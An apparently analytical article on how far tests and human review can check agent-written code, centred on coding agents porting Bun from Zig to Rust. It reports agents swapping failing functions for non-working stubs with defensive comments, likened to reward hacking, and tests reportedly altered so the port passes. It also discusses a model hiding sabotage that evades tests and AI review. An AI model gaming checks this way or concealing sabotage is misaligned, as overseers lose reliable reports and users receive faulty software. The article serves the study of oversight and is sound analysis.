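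Human reviewers are most useful for catching faults that agents are likely to miss or that would do the most damage. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, says most of his company's low-risk changes already go out without human review. He would send changes to payments, access rules and database structure to an engineer who owns that part of the system. This works only if reviewers can recognise a risky change. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said their reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

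## Bun: half a million lines rewritten by agents and checked by tests

At the company with 802 developers, people still looked at about two-thirds of the pull requests. In May 2026, the maintainers of Bun, an open-source program that runs and builds JavaScript applications, merged a change too large for anyone to read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

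That engineer was Jarred Sumner, who created Bun. He and his team work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, so the company needed the rewrite to work, and it could also use a success to advertise its models. Most of the figures come from Sumner, though the code is public and outsiders have examined it.

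The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a year of full-time work.

### How 64 agents shared the work

In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves. Bun's developers sometimes forgot to do so, released the same memory twice, or used it after releasing it, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

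Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository. For each task, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections.

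The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a copy of the code ran Git commands that interfered with each other's work. Sumner banned those commands. Later, the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. When told to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the job, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

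The stubs resemble reward hacking, but Sumner could correct the problem quickly because he was watching the output and could see what the compiler had accepted.

### What the tests and reviewers checked

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Every test eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner merged the change on May 14, after confirming that the tests were really running.

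The reviewing agents were also Claude, but they saw only the proposed change, not the first agent's reasoning. In one case, a reviewer caught new code that released memory while an outside library was still using it, even though the code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences.

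Sumner estimates that the work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three engineers a year. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that this figure seems to exclude the servers that ran the tests, and that Anthropic's staff and agents kept working on the code after the merge. The first stable release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. The team also added many features in that time, so the port didn't cause the whole delay, but the 11 days cover only the time it took to pass the tests.

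### Why a port is easier to check than a new feature

In a port, the old program defines what the new one should do. If a tester isn't sure how Bun should read a damaged file, they can run the Zig version to find out. Mechanize's replication training uses the same advantage. The tests also existed before the port, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to make this translation pass. Because the agents translated file by file and kept the old structure, a reviewer could also compare each new function with its original.

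Bun has since used this approach again. Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) announce a built-in TypeScript type checker, ported from an existing one, that passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

With a new feature, someone first has to decide what the program should do. One example from Bun is how it checks the certificate that shows a program has reached the right server over a secure connection. Until version 1.4.1, Bun's `fetch()` could check the certificate against a name the program had put in its request instead of the one in the web address. One part of Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace, works the same way, but another part uses the web address. Bun's developers eventually decided their old rule was insecure. A test could have confirmed that Bun followed either rule, but it couldn't have shown which rule was right.

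The port's success is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would design half a million lines of new software from a vague request.

### The mistakes that got through

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the port. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from release builds, along with any code inside it. One translated line did its work inside a `debug_assert!`, so a feature that updates web pages during development worked in debug builds of Bun but sometimes failed in the release build. An agent also left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed,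 but a test with a few thousand files would not have reached it.

Claude Code's users were running the Rust version of Bun well before the stable release. Sumner says Anthropic switched in June and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. This is good evidence that the port worked for one large application, but other programs rely on other parts of Bun.

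Two weeks after the wider release, Sumner's notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least 13 fixes for regressions in version 1.4.0. Some web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less were cut off early, downloads could lose their last part, and a command for deleting folders failed, which affected the database tool Prisma. Sumner doesn't attribute these regressions to the port in the notes. According to the team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), the release also fixed more than 2,900 issues and rewrote Bun's version of two Node.js networking modules. We can't tell how many of the regressions the port caused, or whether a human team would have introduced fewer.

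### Which errors can training and tests both miss?

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts that the tests were good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he asks why anyone should trust them to check a million new lines when they had missed the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. Kelley isn't neutral, since he had fallen out with Bun's developers and his foundation lost their donations of $60,000 a year. He also calls the code unreviewed, although agents reviewed every line.

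His question still matters, because where the tests were too thin to reveal a fault in the Zig code, they can also miss a new fault in the Rust code. Tests don't need to catch every old bug to show that a translation is faithful, though, and Rust's compiler now catches many of the memory errors the tests used to miss.

A perfect test result is less informative because the agents kept working until every test passed. If a port started with 1,000 mistakes and the tests could detect 95% of them, this process would leave the 50 that the tests can't detect. A port that started with 5,000 mistakes would be left with 250, and it would also pass every test.

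RL with test rewards doesn't discourage mistakes that the tests miss, and if developers check the model's work with tests that have the same gaps, they won't catch those mistakes either. Such mistakes include security holes, failures on very large projects or after weeks of running, and errors in the specification, since the code and the tests may both follow the same wrong rule.

We can't trace any of Bun's regressions to training, because Anthropic hasn't published how it graded Fable 5's coding tasks. A tired human translator could easily have made the `debug_assert!` mistake. Wherever the first mistake comes from, the risk depends on whether the later checks have the same gaps.

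Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to catch, because code that does harm only when it receives a secret input would pass every ordinary test. Nobody has reported anything like this in Bun, but Claude wrote most of the port, reviewed it, and carried out 11 rounds of security review after the merge. A fault that Claude tends to miss, or one that a future model deliberately hid, could go undetected at all three stages.

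Other kinds of checks help because they can catch errors that tests miss. *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of changes to Bun, reports that work with a tool called Miri led to a fix for a serious memory error in the week of the merge. Miri runs Rust code and checks whether it breaks the language's rules, so it can find errors even when the program gives the right answer. Bun's team also uses fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. Sumner says the team fuzzed the Zig version too, but Kelley says the team told him at the time that it was not fuzzing anything.

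About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can do things Rust's compiler can't verify. A mistake inside one of these blocks can corrupt memory used elsewhere. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a Bun user, takes the amount of `unsafe` code as a sign that the rewrite failed to deliver memory safety. That goes too far, since most of the code is now outside such blocks and many of them only call older C or C++ libraries.

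### Tests the agent can read or change

Tests are better evidence when the agent can't influence them. Bun's tests existed before the port, so the agents couldn't write easy ones to suit their code. But the agents could see which tests had failed and why, and they kept making changes until those tests passed. An agent that can see the expected answer may write code that handles only that case. If it can also edit the test, it can change the expected answer to match its code's output.

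Sumner reports that the port did not skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits to them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics had found tests altered so that the Rust version would pass.

Editing a test can be legitimate. One old test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 layers of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each layer, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Changing that test would be reasonable, but an agent could give an equally convincing reason for weakening a test that had found a real fault. Someone has to read each changed test and decide whether the change was justified, which is much less work than reading a million lines of code.

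A stricter arrangement would keep the original tests where agents can't edit them and hold some back until the work is finished. Developers could use the hidden tests to estimate how many faults remain, which they can't do with tests the agents have already worked through. RL environments in the SWE-bench format hide their tests for similar reasons. Version 1.4 also passes 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than version 1.3 did. Node.js's developers wrote those tests, so Bun's agents didn't decide what they require, but Bun runs them on every change and agents can work towards passing them too.

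### How much code do people still read?

Bun's agents now produce changes faster than its team can deal with them. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By mid-August there were more than 5,000 open pull requests in total, according to Piirainen, who quotes Sumner as saying that most now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

Large AI companies also say that AI writes most of their code. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Google gives a figure of 75%. Both companies sell coding agents and did the counting themselves. The percentages are also a poor measure of how much work people still do. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and agents add another 400, AI's share rises to 80%. A single huge change can also distort the figure. Bun merged its port in May 2026, but it's unclear whether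 Anthropic counted it.

These shares also don't show whether anyone read the code. For example, *We have a Slopware Factory*, from Sentry, which makes software for finding errors, describes an employee asking the company's agent, Junior, to remove an experimental task board. Junior found the right code, deleted it and opened a pull request. The employee glanced at the change, approved it and set it to merge automatically, trusting the tests to catch any mistakes. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the employee's time.

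This seems reasonable for a small deletion that is easy to undo. But the approval satisfied Sentry's requirement for human review, so the records would look the same as if someone had read every line. The employee jokes that the agent would surely never delete regression tests, but a quick glance could miss such a deletion.

In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) argues that developers should stop reading code altogether. He says most human review he saw was about style and egos, while a model can review a change as many times as someone will pay for. He writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. Automatic rules check the code for typical AI mistakes, and models other than the one that wrote it do the review. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check that the scores match the games, that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds,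 and that no passwords leak into the logs.

This is better than trusting the author's tests, because Martin decides what the program should do and different models are less likely to share a blind spot. He admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that review used to teach people how their software worked. The weak point is that agents write the tests, and he doesn't read those line by line either. He would notice a wrong score when he tried the service, but if the test for leaked passwords checked only one log file, he could miss a password in another.
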